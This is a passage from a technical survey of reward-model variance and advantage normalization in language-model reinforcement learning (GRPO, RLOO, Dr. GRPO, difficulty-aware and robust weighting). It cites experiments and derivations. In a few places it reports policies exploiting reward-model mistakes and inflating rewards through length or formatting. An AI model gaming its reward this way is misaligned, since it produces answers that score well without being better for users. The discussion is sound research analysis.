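The responses that annotators compare also affect the spread. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and his co-authors measured this effect using ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judges. They used ArmoRM's scores as the reference reward and trained five new reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled.

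The experimenters varied only the share of prompts whose comparison used two responses sampled from the policy they were about to train. The other prompts kept their responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The experimenters also built a reward model that ranks all responses exactly as the reference does but gives them rewards that are much closer together. They put all rewards on a common scale and measured how much the rewards varied among a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's responses to the same prompt, using the variance averaged over prompts.

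| Reward | Average reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Reference ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

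Training on the policy's own responses doubled the variance, making the typical spread about 1.4 times as wide. Some of this increase seems justified, since these reward models also ranked the policy's responses more accurately, meaning that they put a larger share of pairs in the same order as the reference reward did. But all five spread their scores more widely than the reference reward did, even though they put at least a third of the policy's pairs in the wrong order. Much of their spread therefore can't reflect differences in the reference reward.

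This result suggests one way the spread could become uneven across prompts. A developer might collect fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses for everyday chat but rely on an older dataset for medical questions. If the effect also holds within each kind of prompt, the chat prompts would get a wider spread and more influence on the policy simply because their data are newer. The experiment averaged over all prompts, so it didn't test this.

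Razin and his co-authors then trained the policy on each reward with RLOO, which keeps differences in spread. After one pass through the prompts, average variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.834 with the gain in the reference reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with both gains, partly because the comparison included the compressed reward model, which was perfectly accurate but which the policy learned from slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in the reference reward best, with a correlation of 0.940. The correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models, so the exact values don't mean much, but the difference between the compressed model and the others is clear.

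For about the first two passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the reference reward faster than training on the reference reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the reference reward, and could reverse as the policy exploited the models' mistakes.

The paper also proves that a low average variance slows the whole training run, which goes beyond the 2023 limit on a single gradient. The time needed to raise the average reward on any one prompt by a fixed amount grows at least like

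$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[s(x')^2\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the spread $s(x')$ belongs to the starting policy. Cutting the average variance to a thousandth thus makes this lower bound ten times as long. The average covers all training prompts, including those other than the one whose reward is to rise, because all of them move the same parameters. The proof has to rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly, which it does by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

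A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. Training with a reward model that ranks all responses correctly can still take arbitrarily long to improve this policy, if the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Training can be much faster with a reward model that gets almost every comparison wrong but scores one good response far above the rest.

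When reward variance is high, a policy learns faster to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not it is good. In another experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest on the RewardBench benchmark (65.4, compared with 90.9 for the best) and had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the reference reward.

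All these experiments compare different reward models, not different prompts under one reward model. A high average variance can come from a moderate spread on every prompt or from a very wide spread on a few, and these two cases would divide the policy's learning differently. So the correlations are no reason to expect that, within a single run, the reference reward improves most on the prompts with the widest spread.

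### Length and formatting

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that annotators choose the longer response in 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. A reward model given only which response was longer should score the longer one 0.24 to 0.53 higher.

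Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which has each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. The reward model scored the better response higher 87.6% of the time when that response had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when the worse response was more elaborate.

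If reward gaps vary from pair to pair along a bell curve of the same width in all three cases, these percentages give a rough estimate of the average gaps. With matched styles, the average gap would favour the better response by 0.54 standard deviations. A more elaborate style would shift that average by 0.61 standard deviations in one direction and 0.73 in the other. On this benchmark, style would therefore affect the reward at least as much as the difference in quality does.

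A preference for length affects different prompts to different degrees even if the reward model applies it equally everywhere. Write the reward as $q+b\ell$, where $q$ is the part that reflects quality, $\ell$ is the length and $b$ is the size of the bias. The within-prompt variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(q)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)+2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ell)$$

with all three terms taken over the policy's responses to that prompt. If the answers to the necklace question range from 53 to 356 words, length can add a lot to the spread. It adds almost nothing to the spread for the capital of France, where nearly every response is "Paris". Open-ended prompts would then gain influence because they leave the length of the answer open, whatever their stakes.

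The developers' choice of data can change the size of this bias considerably. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affects the reward model's losses on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style favoured the worse response and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it favoured the better one, while overall accuracy hardly changed. By the same rough calculation, the average shift due to style fell from 0.67 to 0.23 standard deviations, while the advantage of the better response stayed near 0.5. The comparisons were the same, so the annotators' judgements alone don't determine how much style contributes to a reward gap.

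RM-Bench creates its differences in style deliberately, however, and one policy's responses to the same prompt may be more alike in style. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, gives some reason to think so. It analyzes five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The highest-scoring response was the longest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance, and preferred responses were on average only 7.5% longer than rejected ones.

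*PIKA* concludes that length isn't the main influence on these rewards, which seems right, since a correlation of 0.31 means that a linear relation with length accounts for about 10% of the variance. But that figure combines all the prompts, so it mixes differences between prompts with differences among responses to the same prompt, and only differences among responses to the same prompt contribute to reward spread. Within a typical prompt, length could account for more or less than 10% of the variance, and the share could vary greatly between prompts.

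### Spread by type of prompt

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured reward spread for different types of prompt under one learned reward model. It also found none that measured how much of this spread was due to length or formatting.

The closest reports concern a reward model's scores as a whole. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that scores are distributed differently across task domains, and its method rescales them within each domain before selecting prompts for training. The distributions could differ in average, spread or both, but only the differences in spread would affect the policy gradient.

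Reward scores certainly differ between prompts partly because their averages differ. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that, on HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variance in scores from six public reward models, but close to none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. The reward models thus scored some prompts' responses well above those of others where people saw no such difference. Histograms of scores for medical prompts and for recipes could look very different for this reason alone.

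Hong and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Song and others to set the spread deliberately by type of question. The reward model would be trained with one kind of loss on open-ended questions, where ambiguous preferences are acceptable, and another on closed questions, which call for clear-cut rewards. Hong and colleagues object that someone has to label the type of every question first, and that many questions have both open and closed parts. The request for five vegetarian dinners has both, since anyone can check whether a main ingredient repeats, but people will differ about which dinners sound good.

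A developer could make the missing measurement without much difficulty by sampling 16 responses to each of several thousand prompts. They could subtract each prompt's average reward and average length from those of its responses, then compare the remaining differences in reward and length separately for medical questions, recipes, stories and so on. A second reward model, trained on the same comparisons with a different random seed, would show how much of each prompt's spread comes from chance in training.

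## Rules that change how much each prompt counts

If a developer suspects that some of a prompt's reward spread is accidental, they can multiply the prompt's advantages by a positive number during the policy's training. This changes how much the prompt counts without retraining the reward model. The table shows how the three simplest choices of multiplier affect the dinner request (A), the bear story (B) and the tablet question (C), assuming exact averages over the policy's responses.

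| Rule | Multiplier | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| Own-spread division (GRPO) | 1 / the prompt's own spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Shared-spread division | 1 / 1.19 for all three | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Without division by the reward spread, the only inputs are the rewards and each group's average, so the gaps between the reward model's scores determine how much more prompt A counts than prompt B. This weighting reflects how much is at stake in each prompt, or how reliable its rewards are, only to the extent that the gaps do.

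Shared-spread division uses one standard deviation for the whole batch, here 1.19, the root mean square of the three spreads. A still has eight times the gradient of B and 25 times that of C, so this rule doesn't change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. It keeps the step size steady if the reward model's overall scale changes, which the Adam optimizer mostly does anyway. It also changes how strongly the KL penalty counts against the reward.

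Dividing each prompt's advantages by its own reward spread gives A and B equal weight. This is an improvement if the difference between their reward gaps is an accident of how the reward model was made, and a loss otherwise. C still gets a fifth of A's gradient, because the rule equalizes advantages, not gradients.

Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would make the gradients of A and C equal, at 0.25 each. But it would give B a gradient of 2, so the prompt whose responses get almost the same reward would dominate the batch.

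*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that dividing by a very small spread can make gradients unstable. Implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, mainly to avoid dividing by zero. A larger $\varepsilon$ means the division only partly removes the effect of spread. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, A's gradient is 1.8 times B's. A developer who knew how much of the spread was noise could set $\varepsilon$ near that level, so that the division wouldn't magnify the gradients of prompts whose spread is mostly noise.

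### The objective behind own-spread division

With right-or-wrong rewards, own-spread division has an exact interpretation. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the average reward is $p$ and the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The divided gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO with large groups thus maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts, whereas training without division maximizes the average of $p$. Raising a success rate from 0 to 10% adds 0.64 to the arcsine objective, and so does raising it from 90% to 100%. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20.

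Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several other training methods also maximize some increasing function of $p$. One of them is rejection sampling, which trains only on correct responses. The table gives the weight of a small gain in success rate, relative to the same gain at 50%.

| Method, with large groups | What it maximizes | At 5% | At 50% | At 95% |
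|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Own-spread division | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Division by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 5.3 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias". Its remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages match RLOO's up to a constant factor. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, which had made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. The paper tests both changes together, so its experiments don't isolate the effect of removing the standard deviation.

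Extreme prompts can still get smaller gradients than other prompts, despite their extra weight. If each prompt has one logit, the divided gradient is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a success rate $p$ of 50% and 0.22 at 5%. Division favors extreme prompts only in comparison with the undivided gradients, which are 0.25 and 0.05.

Whether this is a bias depends on the objective. Liu and colleagues point out that neither division appears in the gradient of the expected reward. For math problems with an automatic check, the expected reward is average accuracy, so this is a good argument if accuracy is the goal. The argument is weaker for a learned reward, because the expected reward then adds up units that may not be worth the same on different prompts.

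*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which has four of the same authors, finds that GRPO is biased towards *easier* questions. It compares GRPO with maximizing $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla_\theta\,p/p$. Relative to this gradient, dividing by each prompt's own reward spread multiplies the prompt's weight by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which grows with the success rate. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, which compares GRPO with maximizing $p$.

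Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$. They also note that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum with all of them, answering every question correctly. But a real model shares its parameters among prompts and stops training before it has solved everything, so the choice of function can still affect which prompts improve.

### What happens in small groups

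The arcsine objective assumes that the group is large enough to measure the spread accurately. In practice, a group of eight responses to a hard problem often contains no correct answer and contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick give the exact average for a prompt with one logit and groups of $G$ responses, $k$ of them correct:

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom Gk p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

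For large groups this approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With eight responses, a prompt with a 50% success rate reaches 93% of that limit, but one with a 5% success rate reaches only 54%. Reaching 95% takes 11 responses for the first prompt and 69 for the second.

The difficulty bias is therefore much weaker at common group sizes. Dividing the sum by $p(1-p)$ gives the weight on a small gain in success rate. This weight never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$. With groups of eight, the prompt at 5% gets about 1.3 times the weight of the prompt at 50%, not 2.3 times, and no prompt gets more than about 1.4 times.

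Bay and Yearick's calculations for the Big-Math collection show the same effect. In the large-group limit, dividing by each prompt's own reward spread raises the share of the total gradient that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight and the same starting difficulties, the share was 14.3% without division and 17.0% with it. The simulation gave each of its 6,000 prompts a separate parameter, so it tests the formula but not how prompts compete in a language model.

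The formula also applies to A, B and C, because the size of the reward gap cancels out when only two rewards are possible. In groups of eight, own-spread division gives A and B an average gradient of 0.46 each and C 0.026. A's gradient is 18 times C's, compared with 25 times without division and 5 times in the large-group limit. Small groups therefore remove most of the advantage C would gain from the division, but the division still removes the difference between A and B.

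Some methods replace groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. If the replacement comes from a new random prompt, the relative weights stay the same on average, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. If the trainer instead keeps sampling answers to the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, a prompt with a 5% success rate ends up with nearly four times the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

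Keeping only mixed groups also distorts the advantages. A mixed group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its measured success rate is at least 12.5%. If the true rate is 5%, this overestimate makes a correct answer's advantage too small. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error but doesn't remove it.

### Why learned rewards have no such objective

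The arcsine result works because a right-or-wrong reward has only one quantity that can change, so its average determines its spread. The same is true for any prompt with two possible rewards, where that quantity is $p$, the probability of the better response.

A learned reward usually takes many values, so two policies can have the same average reward but different spreads. Suppose the bear story has three versions, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always writes the version with reward 1 has an average of 1 and a spread of 0. A policy that writes each of the other two versions half the time also has an average of 1, but its spread is 1.

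In that case, the divided gradient isn't the gradient of any fixed objective. We can show this by taking the policy through a loop and adding up the changes in average reward, each divided by the current spread.

| Change to the policy | Change in average reward | Spread | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the average from 0.9 to 1.1 | +0.2 | 0.4 | +0.50 |
| Widen the spread at an average of 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 |
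| Lower the average from 1.1 to 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Narrow the spread at an average of 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 to 0.4 | 0 |

The policy is back where it started, but the total is +0.25. If the divided gradient were the gradient of a fixed objective, the total would be zero, because the objective would have the same value at the start and the end. Dividing each prompt's gradient by its own reward spread follows a fixed objective only if each prompt's average reward determines its spread.

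This matters when improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another. Without division, training aims for the highest total reward, so a developer can at least say what the intended compromise is. With own-spread division and a learned reward, how much each prompt counts relative to the others depends on how the prompts' spreads change during training. If the policy's bear stories become more uniform but no better on average, the multiplier on that prompt increases.

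A simple alternative is to measure each prompt's reward spread once, under the starting policy, and divide the prompt's rewards by that number throughout training. The objective then stays fixed as the sum of the prompts' average rewards, each divided by a constant. This removes differences in scale at the start but still lets a prompt's gradient shrink as the policy masters it. The developer must sample enough responses per prompt beforehand to measure the spread well, and the constants may become outdated as the policy changes.

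### A spread shared among similar prompts

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, propose a rule between own-spread and shared-spread division. Their method, Durian, is for models that answer questions about images, with right-or-wrong rewards. It estimates two kinds of difficulty:

- *Visual difficulty.* The method splits an image into patches and measures how varied their features are. It then sorts the prompts in a batch into the least complex quarter, the middle half and the most complex quarter.
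- *Reasoning difficulty.* The method averages the log-probability that the model gave to its own responses, and sorts the prompts into groups by this measure of confidence.

The method still subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, but it divides the result by the standard deviation of all rewards in the prompt's difficulty group. This gives one advantage for visual difficulty and another for reasoning difficulty. The method adds both to the ordinary GRPO advantage with adjustable coefficients, so part of the total is still divided by the standard deviation of the prompt's own rewards.

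The aim is to keep prompts with nearly uniform results from getting a tiny divisor. Differences in spread still affect the gradients within a difficulty group. If A and B shared a group and C were alone in another, and the shared spread were computed after subtracting each prompt's average reward, the gradients for A, B and C would be 0.70, 0.09 and 0.10. Compared with the undivided gradients, C gains on both of the others, while A's gradient is still eight times B's. The rule therefore removes differences in scale only between groups. It directs learning toward prompts with more room for improvement if image complexity and the model's confidence identify those prompts, but neither measures room for improvement directly.

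Dropping the division is simpler and keeps the distinctions between responses to the same prompt. Those responses all have the same divisor, so subtracting the average already preserves their order and relative distances, and the division affects only how the prompt compares with others. Li and colleagues reject this option, arguing incorrectly that it loses useful distinctions between responses in a group.

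Durian's formula would also need to change to suit learned rewards. It computes the shared standard deviation without first subtracting each prompt's average, so differences between the averages count too. This is useful with right-or-wrong rewards, because if half the prompts in a group are always solved and the other half are never solved, the standard deviation is 0.5 instead of zero. With a learned reward, the averages include arbitrary constants. If one prompt's rewards all lie near 5 and another's near −2, the shared standard deviation is about 3.5 even though each prompt has almost no spread.

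The experiments trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 2,100 geometry problems with eight responses each, then tested it on four benchmarks of mathematical reasoning with images and one of visual perception. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* reports an average gain of 11.3%. A summary of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes this as an improvement to the open-source model. If so, the figure combines the benefit of the new divisor with whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have gained.

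### More weight for the groups that do worst

Training for the highest average can leave a small group of prompts far behind. Group distributionally robust optimization instead minimizes the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_q\,\sum_b q_b\,L_b(\theta)$$

Here $L_b$ is the average loss on group $b$, and the weights $q_b$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply a softer version to mathematics problems. They sort the problems into ten bins by pass@8, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and update the bins as the model improves. They track a running average $S_b$ of each bin's loss and multiply every advantage in the bin by

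$$\min\{e^{\eta S_b},\,15\}$$

where $\eta$ is 0.65 and $S_b$ has upper and lower limits. GRPO has already divided these advantages by each prompt's own spread, so the bin's weight comes on top of the usual equalization.

Extra weight is meant to go to problems with more room for improvement, but the bins measure this only coarsely. A problem that the model solves in more than 25% of single attempts has a pass@8 above 90% and lands in the top bin. If a checker could grade their answers, A, B and C would all get the same multiplier, even though the model fails half the time on two of them and 1% of the time on the other.

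The loss is also a doubtful measure of failure. Panaganti and colleagues define it as the negative of GRPO's training objective, averaged over a prompt's responses. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so apart from the KL penalty, this average is zero for both solved and stuck prompts until the policy moves away from the version that produced the responses. Differences between bins can therefore come only from that penalty and from how the policy shifts during the updates.

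Early in training, the weights favoured bins with a higher pass@8 than the typical prompt had, and the largest model's weights later shifted slightly the other way. Panaganti and colleagues highlight a concentration of weight in the bins with a pass@8 of 60–90%, where 11–25% of single attempts succeed. This may be a sensible allocation, because those problems have plenty of room for improvement and produce enough correct answers to learn from. But it differs from the worst-group rule in the formula, since the weight didn't simply go to the hardest problems.

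The experiments used 14,100 problems and three sizes of the Qwen3 base model, with four responses per prompt during training.

| Model | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, weighted by bin | Pass@8, responses reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In a smaller study on the MATH dataset, the single-attempt success rate in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. The gains in the table are substantial, but they compare the best checkpoint of each run, which increases the influence of chance. The last column shows a separate method that omits the bin weights and instead draws more responses for some bins than for others, keeping the average number per prompt the same. It did about as well, so better gradient estimates may help as much as different weights.

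A learned reward's averages aren't comparable across prompts, so a developer can't use them directly to find the worst groups. The developer would need reference answers or another measure of quality.

### A weight chosen by the designer

The bin weights suggest a more general rule. The developer first equalizes the advantages, then multiplies them by a weight $v(x)$ chosen for a stated reason:

$$A_i=v(x)\,\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s(x)}$$

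Only this rule can use information about stakes that the rewards lack. A developer might label prompts by the harm a bad answer could do, giving the tablet question a weight of 10 and the other two a weight of 1. The large-group gradients would then be 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.0 for C. Without the division, a weight of 10 would have a different effect on each prompt, because it would multiply an unknown mixture of real importance and accidental scale.

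The division also discards any useful information in the reward gap, so $v(x)$ has to restore it. B's gradient is as long as A's, although the reward model hardly distinguishes the two versions of the bear story. If the gap is small because readers disagree, B should get a lower weight for poor reliability. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons could help estimate that reliability.

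A large weight has no effect on a group of responses that all get the same reward. When the policy gives sound advice about the tablets 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight have no bad answer, so their advantages are zero whatever the weight. In a group with one bad answer, that answer has an advantage of −2.65, which a weight of 10 turns into −26.5. The prompt therefore has no effect on most updates and a very large effect on a few. Panaganti and colleagues limited advantages to between −5 and 5. A limit like that, if applied after the weighting, would remove most of the weight in the groups where it matters. Drawing 64 responses to the tablet question would increase its influence more steadily, since 47% of the groups would then contain at least one bad answer.

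## Whether training goes better with the spread kept or removed

Two arguments predict opposite effects of own-spread division on training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prompt's reward variance indicates how large a training step can be on that prompt, so division gives each prompt a suitable step. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that division magnifies noise on prompts whose responses hardly differ in quality.

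An experiment can only show whether training goes better with the spread kept or removed if it separates two effects. Removing the division by each prompt's spread changes the relative weight of the prompts, but it also changes the average size of the advantages, which can alter the effective step size and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. A third run that divides all advantages by one shared spread helps, because it differs from the run without division only in overall scale.

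### Reward variance and curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot where the curvature is high, so a standard safe step size is one divided by the highest curvature possible along the step.

Ge and colleagues prove a limit on curvature for right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the curvature of $p$ is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ is a constant that depends on the model. Since $p(1-p)$ is the reward variance, this limit alone would suggest dividing by the variance. But the variance can grow during a step. At a success rate of 1%, a step of the length they allow could raise the rate to about 6%, where the variance is nearly six times as large. They therefore prove a second limit that holds over the whole length of the step:

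$$\text{curvature}\;\le\;\tfrac52\,X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This limit is proportional to the reward spread, which gives a reason to divide by the spread and not by the variance.

Their main theorem is about how small the gradient for one question becomes within $T$ steps, when each step uses one of $n$ questions chosen at random. With own-spread division,

$$\min_{t<T}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\, p(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2n(1-p_0)X^2}{T}\cdot\tfrac52\,\bar s$$

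where $p_0$ is the success rate at the start and $\bar s$ is the average, over the run, of an upper limit on the question's reward spread. Without division, the same bound holds with 1 in place of $\tfrac52\bar s$. Division therefore gives the lower bound when the average spread is below 0.4, which is the spread at a success rate of 20% or 80%. For a question that stays between those rates throughout, division gives the higher bound, by at most a quarter.

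The theorem assumes that each question has exactly one correct response and that the developers know the exact gradient. It also assumes a simplified policy, in which a response's score is a linear function of the parameters, and that no two questions share features, so training on one question leaves the policy's answers to the others unchanged.

That last assumption removes the competition between prompts, so the weights determine only how fast each one improves. The theorem also compares upper limits, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee faster training. Its criterion for success is a small gradient, but a prompt on which the policy is stuck has a small gradient from the start.

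The curvature argument extends to learned rewards in one respect. Tripling all of a prompt's rewards triples both its curvature and its spread, so dividing by the spread would restore a suitable step size. But this holds only if each prompt is a separate task with its own step size, which is not the case when prompts share parameters.

Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, with a guarantee that doesn't need the assumption about unshared features. It draws each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward spread, then divides the prompt's gradient by the spread as usual. Writing $s_i$ for the spread of prompt $i$ and $g_i$ for its undivided gradient, the average update is

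$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\cdot\frac{g_i}{2s_i}=\frac{1}{2\sum_j s_j}\sum_i g_i$$

A prompt with a wide spread gets smaller steps but gets them more often, so the spreads cancel and each prompt has the same relative weight as it would without division. The method with a guarantee for shared parameters therefore keeps the original weights and uses the spread only to decide how to sample. In practice the cancellation is approximate, because the method estimates the spreads from a few responses.

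Ge and colleagues checked the link between variance and curvature by comparing each prompt's reward variance with its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the log-probabilities of responses depend on the parameters. The correlation was 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training and close to zero when they measured them at different points. This result supports the link for rewards of 0 and 1. It can't support the link for differences in reward scale, because Fisher information depends only on the policy, so tripling the rewards doesn't change it.

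### Comparisons with right-or-wrong rewards

In the same paper, Ge and colleagues compared shared-spread division with other methods. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They split the problems into an easy set and a hard set, drew eight responses to each problem, and ran every method with three random seeds.

| Method | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
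|---|---|---|---|
| Own-spread division | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Shared-spread division | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| No division | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

Dividing by each prompt's own reward spread raised final accuracy by 2.1, 2.9 and 4.2 percentage points over not dividing. Dividing by a shared spread, which doesn't change how much each prompt counts relative to the others in a batch, raised it by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 points. The remaining 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 points, or 52–62% of the gain, come from weighting prompts differently. With three seeds, the 1.8-point difference on the hard problems is less than two standard errors.

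Ge and colleagues tried five learning rates for each method and reported all three methods at the rate that suited the undivided run best, which if anything favours that run. Of the experiments discussed here, this one best separates the effect of the weights from that of the overall step size.

The methods performed similarly for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, dividing by each prompt's own spread scored about 7 points higher on the hard problems than not dividing, though the lead later shrank to about 3. Ge and colleagues attribute the early tie to the problems' similar success rates, which make the divisors similar too.

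The results with a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. When Ge and colleagues trained it on harder MATH problems and tested it on the AMC mathematics competition, own-spread division scored about 2 points higher than shared-spread division and 6 points higher than no division, with one run per method. When they trained it on 256 problems of all levels, 68% of which it could already solve, its final accuracy on those problems was 85.9% with own-spread division, 85.4% with shared-spread division and 86.1% with no division. The standard deviation was 0.6 points, so these three results are indistinguishable. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%. Since it gives prompts roughly the same relative weights as no division, its small lead probably comes from using fewer samples on solved problems.

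Right-or-wrong rewards limit how much own-spread division can do. A group of eight responses with at least one right and one wrong answer has a spread between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5. Ge and colleagues note that the same limit applied to the small model, where division did help, so it can't explain the tie on its own. They attribute the difference to the high starting accuracy, which left few problems to learn from. Still, tests on mathematics provide little evidence about division with a learned reward model, whose spread can easily be ten times as wide on one prompt as on another.

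Other comparisons on mathematics have found little effect. Li and colleagues found that no longer dividing by the spread neither helped nor harmed their models when the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on GSM8K for 80 steps. Accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

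Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, so these numbers reflect two changes. Hou also ran a variant that drops only the division by length. At least one of its two runs scored 52.6% or lower, while both Dr. GRPO runs scored higher, which slightly favours dropping the division by spread as well. But two runs of the same method differed by up to 1.8 points, as much as the larger of Dr. GRPO's two leads over the standard run. Hou had no run that divided by a spread shared across prompts, so even a clear difference could have come from a change in step size.

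All these tests measure the share of problems solved. That is a reasonable measure for school mathematics, where no problem matters much more than another, but it can't show whether any method gives more weight to prompts with higher stakes.

### Reward variance as a mixture of signal and noise

Li and colleagues start from the observation that the spread of a learned reward is partly noise. They write a response's reward as

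$$r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $f_i$ is its true utility and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The reward variance on a prompt is then approximately $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Own-spread division brings the total to 1 on every prompt, however much of it is noise.

In an invented example with three prompts, the responses to the first differ clearly in quality, while the responses to the second are almost equally good. The responses to the third are also almost equally good, but the reward model's scores for them are much less certain.

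| | Clear differences | Small differences | Small differences, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Share of variance due to noise | 20% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Typical advantage, no division | 1.12 | 0.51 | 2.00 |
| Typical advantage, own-spread division | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a batch contains only the first two prompts. If the advantages aren't divided by the spread, noise makes up 33% of their total variance. Division raises that share to 58%, because it gives both prompts equal weight even though one prompt's score differences are almost all noise. Li and colleagues have this case in mind, and their argument is right about it.

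The argument depends on the noise being about the same on every prompt. The third prompt has the widest spread because the reward model scores it inaccurately. In a batch with the first and third prompts, training without dividing rewards by their spread gives the third nearly twice the weight of the first, which has real differences between its responses. Noise then makes up 81% of the variance, compared with 60% when the rewards are divided. The bear story could be a prompt like the third.

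A developer who knew both variances could multiply each prompt's undivided advantages by the share of its variance that is real, here 0.8, 0.04 and 0.0025. This would give the best linear estimate of the true differences in utility. Neither keeping the spread nor dividing it out gives that estimate, and the spread alone doesn't show how much of it is real.

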